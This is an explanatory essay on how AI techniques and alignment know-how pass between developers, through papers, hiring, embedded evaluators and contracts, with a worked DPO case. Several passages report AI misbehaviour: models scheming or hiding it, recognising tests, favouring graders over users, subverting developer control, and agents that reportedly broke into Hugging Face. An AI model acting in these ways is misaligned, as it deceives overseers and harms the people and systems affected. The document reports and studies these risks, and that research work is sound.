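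In California, the main legal tool left to an AI developer is trade secret law. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

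Both lawsuits relied on the claim that people had taken documents or code. A company can identify this kind of knowledge most easily in court, because a copied file leaves a record. A researcher who copies nothing but remembers which training methods worked and which failed is much harder to sue. Some of what she remembers may legally be a trade secret, but her old employer would have to separate it from her general skill and then prove that her new employer was using it.

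## How does know-how pass between AI developers?

Machine learning researchers can publish more of a technique than a laser physicist could. A paper describes the method, and the accompanying code carries it out. They may also release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can use the model without training one themselves. Weights resemble the living cells that biotechnology inventors deposited with their patents, because the recipient gets something that works but doesn't necessarily learn how to make another.

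Many authors release only some of the code, data and weights behind their papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sampled papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, and used an AI system to check what their authors had released. Of the 687 papers it could fully check, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked the weights and 13% lacked the code. The rest reported no experiments or depended on material that outsiders could not get.

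Researchers can often reproduce machine-learning results without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that did so for 162 of the 255 papers it attempted, or 64%. By contrast, nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone.

### What the papers leave out

Even so, about a third of those attempts failed, and published papers omit things a reader needs. Of the 100 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues chose for their tests, only 20 gave enough information to determine directly how much computing the experiment would take.

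*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such gaps by Collins's three types of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what authors leave out, such as which parts of an older program they reused, because they assume their readers know the earlier work. Somatic knowledge comes with practice and includes the ability to judge from a training log whether the program is correct. Collective knowledge consists of the field's customs, such as the usual way to prepare a standard dataset.

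An AI agent, a language model that can use a computer to carry out a task by itself, was built to fill these gaps. It reads the code of related papers, runs and corrects its own program, and looks for patterns across many other programs. On 40 recent papers, the performance of its programs differed from that of the original code by 10% on average.

This shows that much of the missing know-how can be recovered without meeting the authors. But the result is narrower than it looks, because a choice counts as tacit only if the paper alone does not settle it but related code and trial runs do. Anything that nobody can work out from those sources is excluded from the start. Much of what the agent recovers is therefore already written down in a program. As with the sapphire measurement, most of it could have been written in the paper but was left out.

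Judgement about experiments is harder to find in documents. Salunkhe and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide for themselves which results to trust. The largest models also cost so much to train that few people outside these companies can practise. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) describes a "compute divide" that keeps university researchers from the equipment needed to develop competitive models. A technique can therefore have some natural excludability even if its users could explain it, because outsiders have nowhere to learn by doing.

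### Secrets that are a few lines long

Companies deliberately keep other know-how out of papers. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about industrial espionage at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American policy institute, and described "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was asking for government help to protect companies like his and gave no example, so the figure is best read as a rough impression.

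A secret like this isn't tacit, because somebody has written it in a form a machine can follow. A competent engineer who saw the lines could probably use them. An employee could remember them and repeat them to a new employer in a few minutes. That would usually be illegal, but the new employer would then no longer need her, whereas a company can use her judgement only while she works there.

Training recipes, which set out the data and settings for building a model, probably combine written and tacit knowledge. A company must have the recipe in writing because a computer has to follow it. Knowing why the team chose that recipe, what else they tried, and what to change when a larger model behaves differently depends much more on people. A rival that obtained only the file might be able to reproduce the existing model but not develop its successor.

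Companies can also keep publishable knowledge secret. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. The know-how in a delayed paper can still be put into words, but for six months a rival would have to hire someone who has it or discover it independently.

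A secret can be hard to keep once a product is public. In the same talk, Amodei said that OpenAI had made the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps and then train on their own reasoning, within the previous six months, and he mentioned others that Anthropic had made. He also described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce engineering innovations like those of the American developers. He did not say whether papers, recruits or independent work had made this possible. A rival's product at least shows that something can be done. That gives other developers a reason to keep trying, as it did for the Glasgow physicists.

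### How many people move?

Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The table gives, for each developer, the number of people who joined for every one who left and the yearly growth in research and engineering staff.

| Developer | Arrivals per departure | Yearly staff growth |
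|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. A high ratio mostly means that a company is growing fast, and it doesn't show where the arrivals came from. According to Zeki, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went straight to three of its main competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

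Movement between two developers can be very uneven. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Growth explains part of this imbalance, since a young company that more than doubles every year hires widely and has few experienced people to lose.

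SignalFire also found that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 78% at DeepMind. These losses are not unusual for Silicon Valley, given how often its engineers changed jobs in the 1970s.

AI researchers sometimes move in groups. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. Thirteen of the 29 authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper have now left DeepMind. In August several senior Google researchers left together to found the company Discovery Loop. Wall Street analysts kept up their performance when they moved with colleagues. If AI researchers are similar, these groups should bring more usable know-how than the same people would if they left one by one.

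Others go back to a previous employer. In January 2026, a group of staff returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief (Fortune, 2026). A former OpenAI researcher told the magazine that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), a fourth co-founder left Thinking Machines that summer and was reportedly also rejoining OpenAI. People who return can bring back what they learned elsewhere, but those who move mainly for money may not bring the know-how their new employer lacks.

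Researchers also move from American developers to Chinese ones. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì* includes the case of Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at DeepMind who took over ByteDance's model-building division in February 2025. Yao Shunyu, who is known for helping to develop ReAct, left OpenAI for Tencent that December and now runs its work on large models. ReAct is a published method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. Salunkhe and colleagues used a loop of this kind for every agent they tested, and so did the team that built the agent for recovering tacit knowledge. Both teams could take the method from a paper, and Tencent could have done the same without hiring Yao, so it presumably wanted his judgement about what to build next.

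### Does hiring AI staff pay?

If people who change jobs carry valuable know-how, the companies that hire them should do better. Two recent large studies test this, but both use employment records from the data company Revelio Labs, so they are not fully independent.

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to count how many people left AI-related jobs for another company each year from 2010 to 2022. They counted moves among firms with headquarters in the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia, and treated a job as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms.

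Hiring from AI jobs became more concentrated, with the top 10% of hiring firms making 55.8% of these hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Hiring from other jobs was even more concentrated, at about 83% throughout, so AI hiring was becoming more like ordinary hiring.

The leading firms changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms using PageRank, a formula that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages:

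score of firm A = 0.15 / N + 0.85 × the sum, over all other firms B, of (score of B × share of B's leavers who joined A)

A firm scores highly if it hires many people from firms that also score highly. In the United States, 72.6% of firms in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32.0% and 79.8%.

When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its value was about 2.3% higher the following year, allowing for its size, assets and number of AI staff. Firms that rose sharply in the ranking were later worth about 10% more than similar firms that did not. However, their earnings did not clearly increase. Li and colleagues also point out that good prospects may attract both skilled workers and investors.

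*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, November 2025) looked at productivity instead of market value in more than 16,000 American firms from 2010 to 2023. It estimated how much more a firm produced, with the same capital and labour, when it hired AI workers from firms that had invested heavily in AI. The gain was two to three times as large as the gain from similar hiring of other information technology staff.

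Almost all of the benefit came from hiring from firms that had few layers of management or that developed products through quick prototypes and frequent experiments. Wang and colleagues argue that conventional business software comes with manuals and standard procedures, whereas someone using machine learning has to learn how a model behaves with a particular company's data and customers. People learn this by running experiments alongside staff who know the business. The study also found that flat, experimental firms produced AI workers with a wider range of skills, and that these skills were more useful at other firms.

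This explanation is reasonable, and it would fit the evidence that surgeons and analysts lose some of their effectiveness when they leave familiar colleagues, since a generalist depends less on any one team. But experimental firms may also attract more capable people, who would raise productivity wherever they went. Wang and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations with statistical methods, including one based on differences in how states enforce noncompetes. Those differences affect which workers move as well as how many, so the method doesn't remove every doubt.

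Both studies record when a person changed jobs and how a company's value or output changed afterwards, but not what the person knew or whether anyone used it. They therefore don't directly show a method being transferred. Their data end in 2022 and 2023, before most of the recent competition over large language models. Li and colleagues included only publicly traded companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted DeepMind as part of Alphabet. Their results describe companies that employ AI staff, from banks to carmakers, much more than the few that build the leading models.

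### From universities to companies

Houssard cites an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of people with a new doctorate in AI go to companies and about 30% stay in universities. Graduates take techniques with them, as the ordinary graduates who staffed biotechnology firms did. Companies can also often learn from professors without hiring them. In Houssard's sample of about 9,000 AI papers, teams that combined university and company researchers had more successful papers and code than teams from only one side. That may be because firms choose the best academics as partners, a problem that also affected the studies of star scientists.

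In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tracked the departures of AI professors from universities from 2004 to 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups, and those start-ups raised less money. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's large models. Gofman and Jin concluded that the explanation most consistent with their findings was that founders had learned less about AI.

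The findings on individual students in Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* support this. The effect was strongest for students who enrolled after the professor had left and so never met them, and for doctoral students. Doctoral students also suffered most from the dismissals that Waldinger studied. But a department that loses a well-known professor may also attract weaker applicants, and it has fewer contacts to offer a young founder. Counting start-ups does not distinguish these losses from a loss of know-how.

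A follow-up described in Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* found that student outcomes were worse when professors kept a university post while working in industry than when they left completely. The school attributes this partly to the professors being distracted from teaching. A university may also be slow to replace someone who still holds a post. Dual appointments looked better in the biotechnology studies, but those measured the benefits to firms rather than the effects on students.

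None of this shows what the companies gained from the professors they hired. If start-up founders know less because their professors left, that is evidence that people pass on AI know-how by teaching, but only indirect evidence that a developer acquires it by hiring the teacher.

### Can AI agents replace the people?

If an AI agent can read a paper and make its method work, a company may not need to hire anyone who has used the method before. Agents can already do the easiest version of this task, which is rerunning a paper's existing code. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models do this nearly perfectly on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of papers whose results are known to be reproducible.

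Their own test, published in September 2026, is harder because it uses papers as readers find them. They gave agents 100 NeurIPS papers, along with whatever their authors had released, and asked them to reproduce one important result from each. The agents had to install the software, fix errors and run the experiments within a fixed amount of computing time. An AI system then checked the logs, so an agent could not succeed by claiming to have reproduced the result. Human graders, who did not know its scores, agreed with it fairly well.

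| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Agents succeeded less often on papers with less released material, although the groups contain different papers and each agent attempted each paper only once. The low success rate in the first row is more surprising, because the agents had everything they needed and still usually failed. They reached partial results more often. With the weights missing, the strongest agent reached at least a partial result on 67% of papers and the weakest on 27%.

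The agents were too quick to stop, as the Glasgow physicists were at first. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing time was not the main problem. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole program without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper.

These results probably understate what agents could do in late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, three with open weights and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also included only fairly cheap experiments, so the results don't show whether an agent could reproduce a large training run.

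A second test used stronger models and a more difficult task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

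The agents completed all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the authors'. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

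Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who had spent months on a question may have preferred their own approach to it. But the agents also failed to meet their own standard and broke basic rules, such as the length limit, and those failures do not depend on the reviewers' taste. The agents lacked something close to what the developers say their researchers still provide, which is knowing when to trust a result and when to start again.

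Copying a method doesn't require an agent that can do original research, so the reproduction rates are more relevant to whether know-how can spread without people. If those rates improve, the gain could spread quickly, because every company that runs a capable model gets the same skill at once, whereas a person has to teach each newcomer separately. The skill would mostly consist of the field's public customs and debugging habits, because those are what a model can learn from published code.

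Agents are less likely to help with secrets. An unpublished training recipe isn't in public code, so an agent could find it only by rerunning the experiments, which for the largest models takes the money and computers of a leading developer. As agents get better at filling the gaps in published papers, the methods that rivals choose to keep secret will probably make up a larger share of what a company can learn only by hiring.

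## What does the evidence predict for alignment methods?

None of the studies of AI hiring followed a particular technique from its author to its user, so a forecast for alignment methods has to rely on analogy with studies of lasers, gene splicing, patents and stock analysts.

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system behave as intended, or for checking whether it does. Developers need these methods because a language model first learns by predicting large amounts of text, so it picks up people's mistakes along with their knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want its model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers about it. Some methods train the model to give better answers, while others test it for deception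 or monitor it for misbehaviour while it works.

### Recipes, practices and findings

How a method reaches a developer should depend on what the developer's staff must know to use it. A recipe, such as a new training formula published with code, is a procedure that engineers can follow with the equipment they already have.

Some alignment methods are practices that depend on judgement, such as inventing a situation that would tempt a model to deceive its users, or reading transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and noticing that something is wrong. Software helps, but somebody still has to decide which situations are worth testing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that, after the two companies tested each other's models, Anthropic said designing such scenarios "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Anthropic added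 that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas, so the tests work better when organisations share what they learn.

A finding changes what a developer thinks it should work on. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme (covertly work against their developers), has done several studies with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one that found models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) goes on. Anyone can understand this in a minute, but a developer has to believe that it applies to its own models before changing how it trains them.

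Many methods combine a written recipe with tacit judgement. For example, researchers can follow a recipe to train a model not to scheme, but they need judgement to tell whether it has stopped scheming or has only learned to hide it.

The table gives a prediction for each type. All of them are inferences from other fields.

| Type of method | What the developer needs | Predicted route | What would count against the prediction |
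|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe that uses standard components | Engineers who can already train models | A paper, preferably with code | Developers rarely use published recipes until they hire an author |
| Practice | Judgement about tests and transcripts | Weeks or months of joint work | Developers do equally well from written guidance |
| Finding | Confidence in the result and a willingness to act on it | A paper, sooner where staff know the authors | Developers close to the authors act no sooner than others |

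Recipes should spread through papers. In other fields, publications were nearly enough to pass on a technique when readers were skilled, could get standard components and could quickly see whether the technique worked. Engineers at AI developers are skilled and can get standard components. They can also quickly see whether a recipe raises a benchmark score, but not whether it prevents rare or hidden misbehaviour, since a model that passes a test may have learned to recognise the test. Recipes meant to prevent such misbehaviour will probably spread more slowly, even if their code is just as simple.

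Passing on an alignment practice should require joint work, though not always a hire. Most of the main transfers of the TEA laser happened through visits and telephone calls. If a developer hires the person who devised a practice, she may remain its main user for years, as inventors did after they changed firms. If she then leaves, the practice could fall out of use unless she has trained a colleague or turned the procedure into software.

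Findings are easy to write down, so personal contact should matter mainly for trust, and its effect should fade as evidence accumulates. Doctors near a trial's lead author were quicker to prescribe a new cancer drug, but that difference faded in this way.

Developers that do their own alignment research should also learn more from other people's papers, because that research builds their absorptive capacity. A developer that closed its alignment team would lose the team's own results and much of its ability to judge other people's.

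The prediction about recipes is the best supported, because researchers have often reproduced machine-learning results without the original code. The prediction about practices is less certain, because much of the evidence for it concerns skilled work with physical objects. Transcripts are already text, and an experienced reader can annotate examples for others. AI agents may also do some of the reading.

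### A recipe that Meta took from a paper

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a good case for the first prediction. It simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer first trains a model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This older procedure is expensive and often unstable.

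Rafailov and colleagues, who worked at Stanford University and the research institute CZ Biohub, started from a known result about that last stage. The ideal model gives each answer y to a prompt the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, but very costly to calculate. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

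r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

In the standard model of choice that they used, people's preference between two answers depends only on the difference between the rewards. Z therefore cancels, which leaves

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β log(π(B) / π₀(B)) − β log(π(A) / π₀(A))))

If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, the formula gives an 80% chance that people prefer A. A developer can train the model to make people's recorded choices likely under this formula, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and it has the most effect on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

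Fourteen months later, Meta described its use of DPO in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Rafailov and his colleagues had tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Meta used it on a model with 405 billion, in six rounds, each with newly collected human preferences. Meta also tried proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that DPO needed less computation at this scale and performed better, especially at following instructions.

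Meta's engineers had to make two changes. Preferred and rejected answers share special markers that show where a turn in the conversation begins and ends, and the engineers suspected that training was pushing the probability of these markers up and down at once. Models trained this way could repeat the ends of their answers or stop abruptly, so the engineers left the markers out of the calculation. They also added a term that keeps the preferred answers likely, similar to a technique in another recent paper.

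Another developer had a related problem. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes the training of a model called Ling, whose answers did not always follow formatting instructions after DPO. Its engineers added another round of training on pairs of answers with identical reasoning but different formatting, and counted only the formatting in the calculation. So each team had to solve a problem for itself, as laser builders did, but its own engineers were able to solve it. Both teams then published their solutions, so readers don't have to work them out again.

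This fits the prediction about recipes, with some reservations. Meta cited the paper, but its engineers may also have talked to the inventors. The company already had a working system for collecting preferences, and it kept its reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers at another stage, so DPO replaced only one part of a familiar process. DPO is also unusually easy to copy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) links the rapid growth of research on it to its elegance and low computing requirements, so it is a poor guide to methods that are awkward or need a lot of computing.

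### Testers who brought their own tests

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI took the opposite route, beginning with outside testing. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with Apollo, among other organisations, and had given assessors early versions of its o3 model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams apply their own methods in such work. A developer can therefore use the results without learning the methods.

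Joint studies followed, including a stress test of OpenAI's anti-scheming training. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors. They will also study whether training encourages this and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

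The method has moved with the people who practise it, which fits the second prediction, but there are other reasons for them to be at OpenAI. Its unreleased models and training records are not available elsewhere, and an assessment is more useful to the public if outsiders carry it out. If OpenAI's own staff could design and run comparable tests after the team left, that would be evidence that the know-how had passed to OpenAI. Apollo also plans two reports on its methods, which may put some of the practice into writing.

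### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo's team is part of a larger experiment. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The arrangements that followed differ a lot.

In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access to its models, starting with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do limited reviews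 and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Organisations at the middle level see more and can publish without its approval.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Staff can talk to them as to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
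| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records, and conversations with approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

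Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Several researchers accuse OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

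These limits matter for know-how because visitors discover what nobody thought to write down by talking with staff. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and Collins called this problem mismatched salience. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of what staff know but have not written down may therefore never reach the public.

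Most of these programmes are designed to carry knowledge out of the developer, so if its staff learn the evaluators' methods, that is a side effect. Goodfire's arrangement looks the most likely to produce it. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for their results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. If so, it resembles the joint work that helped biotechnology firms, and we would expect OpenAI to take up more of Goodfire's methods than of Transluce's.

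The conditions that help people pass on know-how can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. A long, friendly contract may be the best way to teach a developer a practice, but it may be a bad way to check whether the developer applies it honestly.

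METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Its staff must protect each company's secrets but will keep the general skill they gain at both. An evaluator with several clients could therefore spread good testing practice between rivals that would not share it with each other.

### How the routes compare

A developer can get hold of a method in several other ways.

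| Route | Best suited to | Who can use the method afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with code | Recipes and findings | Any developer with skilled staff | Leaves out judgement |
| Hiring the author | Practices | Mainly the author, at least at first | Use may end when she leaves |
| Visit or dual post | Practices, and recipes that give trouble | Staff who worked with the visitor | Takes up the visitor's time |
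| Fellowship | Training people in a practice | The fellow, wherever she goes next | Passes on more of the host's know-how than the fellow's |
| Embedded evaluator | Practices used as a check | Mainly the evaluator | Depends on the access the developer allows |
| Contract | Practices and unfinished recipes | Depends on how closely the two staffs work together | May compromise independence |

The entries about who can use the method are predictions, and the one about hiring is based on the best data. A visit costs a developer much less than a hire and leaves the method's author free to help rival developers too. But visits took up so much of one laser inventor's year that his own work stopped, which would be a serious drawback in a field with few specialists.

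Dual posts at a university and a company served biotechnology firms well, and they should suit practices that take repeated contact to pass on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that academics constantly move to companies' AI laboratories and back, which has some of the same effect. It also finds that companies' papers receive an outsized share of citations in research on safety and reliability. If that reflects where the know-how is, a professor returning from a company may bring back more alignment knowledge than she took there.

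A fellowship gives an early-career researcher a few months' work beside experienced staff. The evidence that contact with experienced researchers matters is strongest for people who are still learning, such as the doctoral students whose professors the Nazis dismissed. Fellowships should therefore be a good way to train alignment researchers. They are a less obvious way to bring an outside method to a developer, because fellows usually have more to learn from the staff than to teach them.

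### Why developers may not use a method they know about

Researchers who try to influence developers talk about access and authority much more than about missing skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer uses the model internally, often long before then. Many also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. On this view, even the world's best testers could miss these risks if they saw only the finished model.

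Knowing about a problem is not enough either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about developing models. Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said after the company dismissed him that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". According to Boise State Public Radio, he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

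Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It hopes that giving evaluators inside access will close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own.

All these people have an interest in the answer. Evaluators benefit from wider access, a dismissed employee may judge his former employer harshly, and a company will describe its own programme generously. But if access and influence are the main obstacles, as they claim, hiring a method's author will help only if she also gets a say in how the developer trains its models. The studies of citations and star scientists could not measure such influence, because they recorded only where people worked and what they produced.

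### Where the comparison with biotechnology may fail

Star scientists and their firms expected to make money from gene splicing, but an alignment method may bring its user no revenue while taking time and computing or making the product less capable. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competition could drive developers into a race to the bottom, in which they build models faster than safeguards. A developer in such a race would neglect a safety method even if the method were easy to learn.

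This is the most serious difference, because it limits the predictions to methods that a developer wants or is made to use. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to want some methods, as Meta did with DPO. Ignoring safety has also become legally riskier. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general called that incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

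The lack of profit may even help an alignment method spread. A researcher outside a company usually wants every developer to use her method, so she has a reason to publish clear instructions and working code, unlike the scientists who profited from scarce know-how in gene splicing. If incentives caused much of the delay in writing down know-how in biotechnology, the delay should be shorter for alignment methods. This does not apply to researchers inside developers, whose employers may prefer to keep a useful technique to themselves.

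There are also very few developers to study. Perhaps ten companies train leading models, compared with the 342 firms in the biotechnology studies, so one unusual company could determine the result. Following many methods at each developer would partly address this, but methods at the same company share its managers and budget, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred independent firms.

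Developers also do not have to list the alignment methods they use, whereas an inventor must describe an invention to patent it. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, "where possible and relevant". Records will therefore miss some uses of alignment methods, and developers may be more likely to mention methods that make them look careful. Open models are easier to study because their developers often publish long technical papers. Meta's paper, for example, lists the settings for each stage of training.

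Finally, developers may hire researchers whose methods they already favour. A company that has decided to take interpretability seriously will recruit interpretability researchers and use their techniques, some of which it would have used anyway. Singh and Agrawal faced the same problem when studying inventors, and their difference-in-differences comparison can be adapted to alignment methods.

### A test with system cards and papers

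The test would compare how a developer's documented use of a method changes after the developer hires its author with how the developer's use of similar methods changes when their authors stay outside. Researchers would first list published alignment methods and record which authors later joined which developer. They would then pair each method whose author was hired with a control of the same type, about the same age, a similar number of citations and the same record of use at that developer. The control's authors must not have joined any developer during the period.

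Two people who do not know which authors moved would then read every system card and technical paper that the developer published before and after the hire. For each model, they would record whether the developer used the method. The regression has the same form as Singh and Agrawal's:

U = p + g + y + a × After + b × (Hired × After) + error

U is 1 if a model's documents report the method and 0 otherwise. "Hired" is 1 for methods whose author joined the developer. The other terms work as they did for patents, with each method at each developer in place of a patent, and b is again the extra rise in use associated with the hire.

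Suppose, with invented numbers, that documented use rises from 10% to 35% for methods whose authors joined a developer and from 8% to 18% for the controls. The estimated effect is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. With 40 methods in each group, and assuming that developers keep using a method once they adopt it, the standard error would be about 8 points, so the effect would fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the study would need nearly 100 methods in each group, and more if changes in use are correlated among methods at the same developer. One or two years of hiring would probably provide too few methods.

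Estimating b separately for each type of method would test the predictions better than a single average, because hiring should make little difference for recipes and much more for practices. The comparison also gives some protection against the problem of favoured methods. If developers hire authors whose work they already plan to use, documented use should rise after the hire for recipes too. The comparison could still mislead if developers recruit more deliberately for practices, where they know they need the person.

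Researchers would also have to decide who counts as the author. Rafailov and colleagues report that Rafailov derived the formula for DPO, while Eric Mitchell wrote the first code and ran the first experiments. For a practice, it probably matters most whether the developer hired the person who designed and ran the tests. A senior co-author who supervised the tests may know much less about how to carry out the practice.

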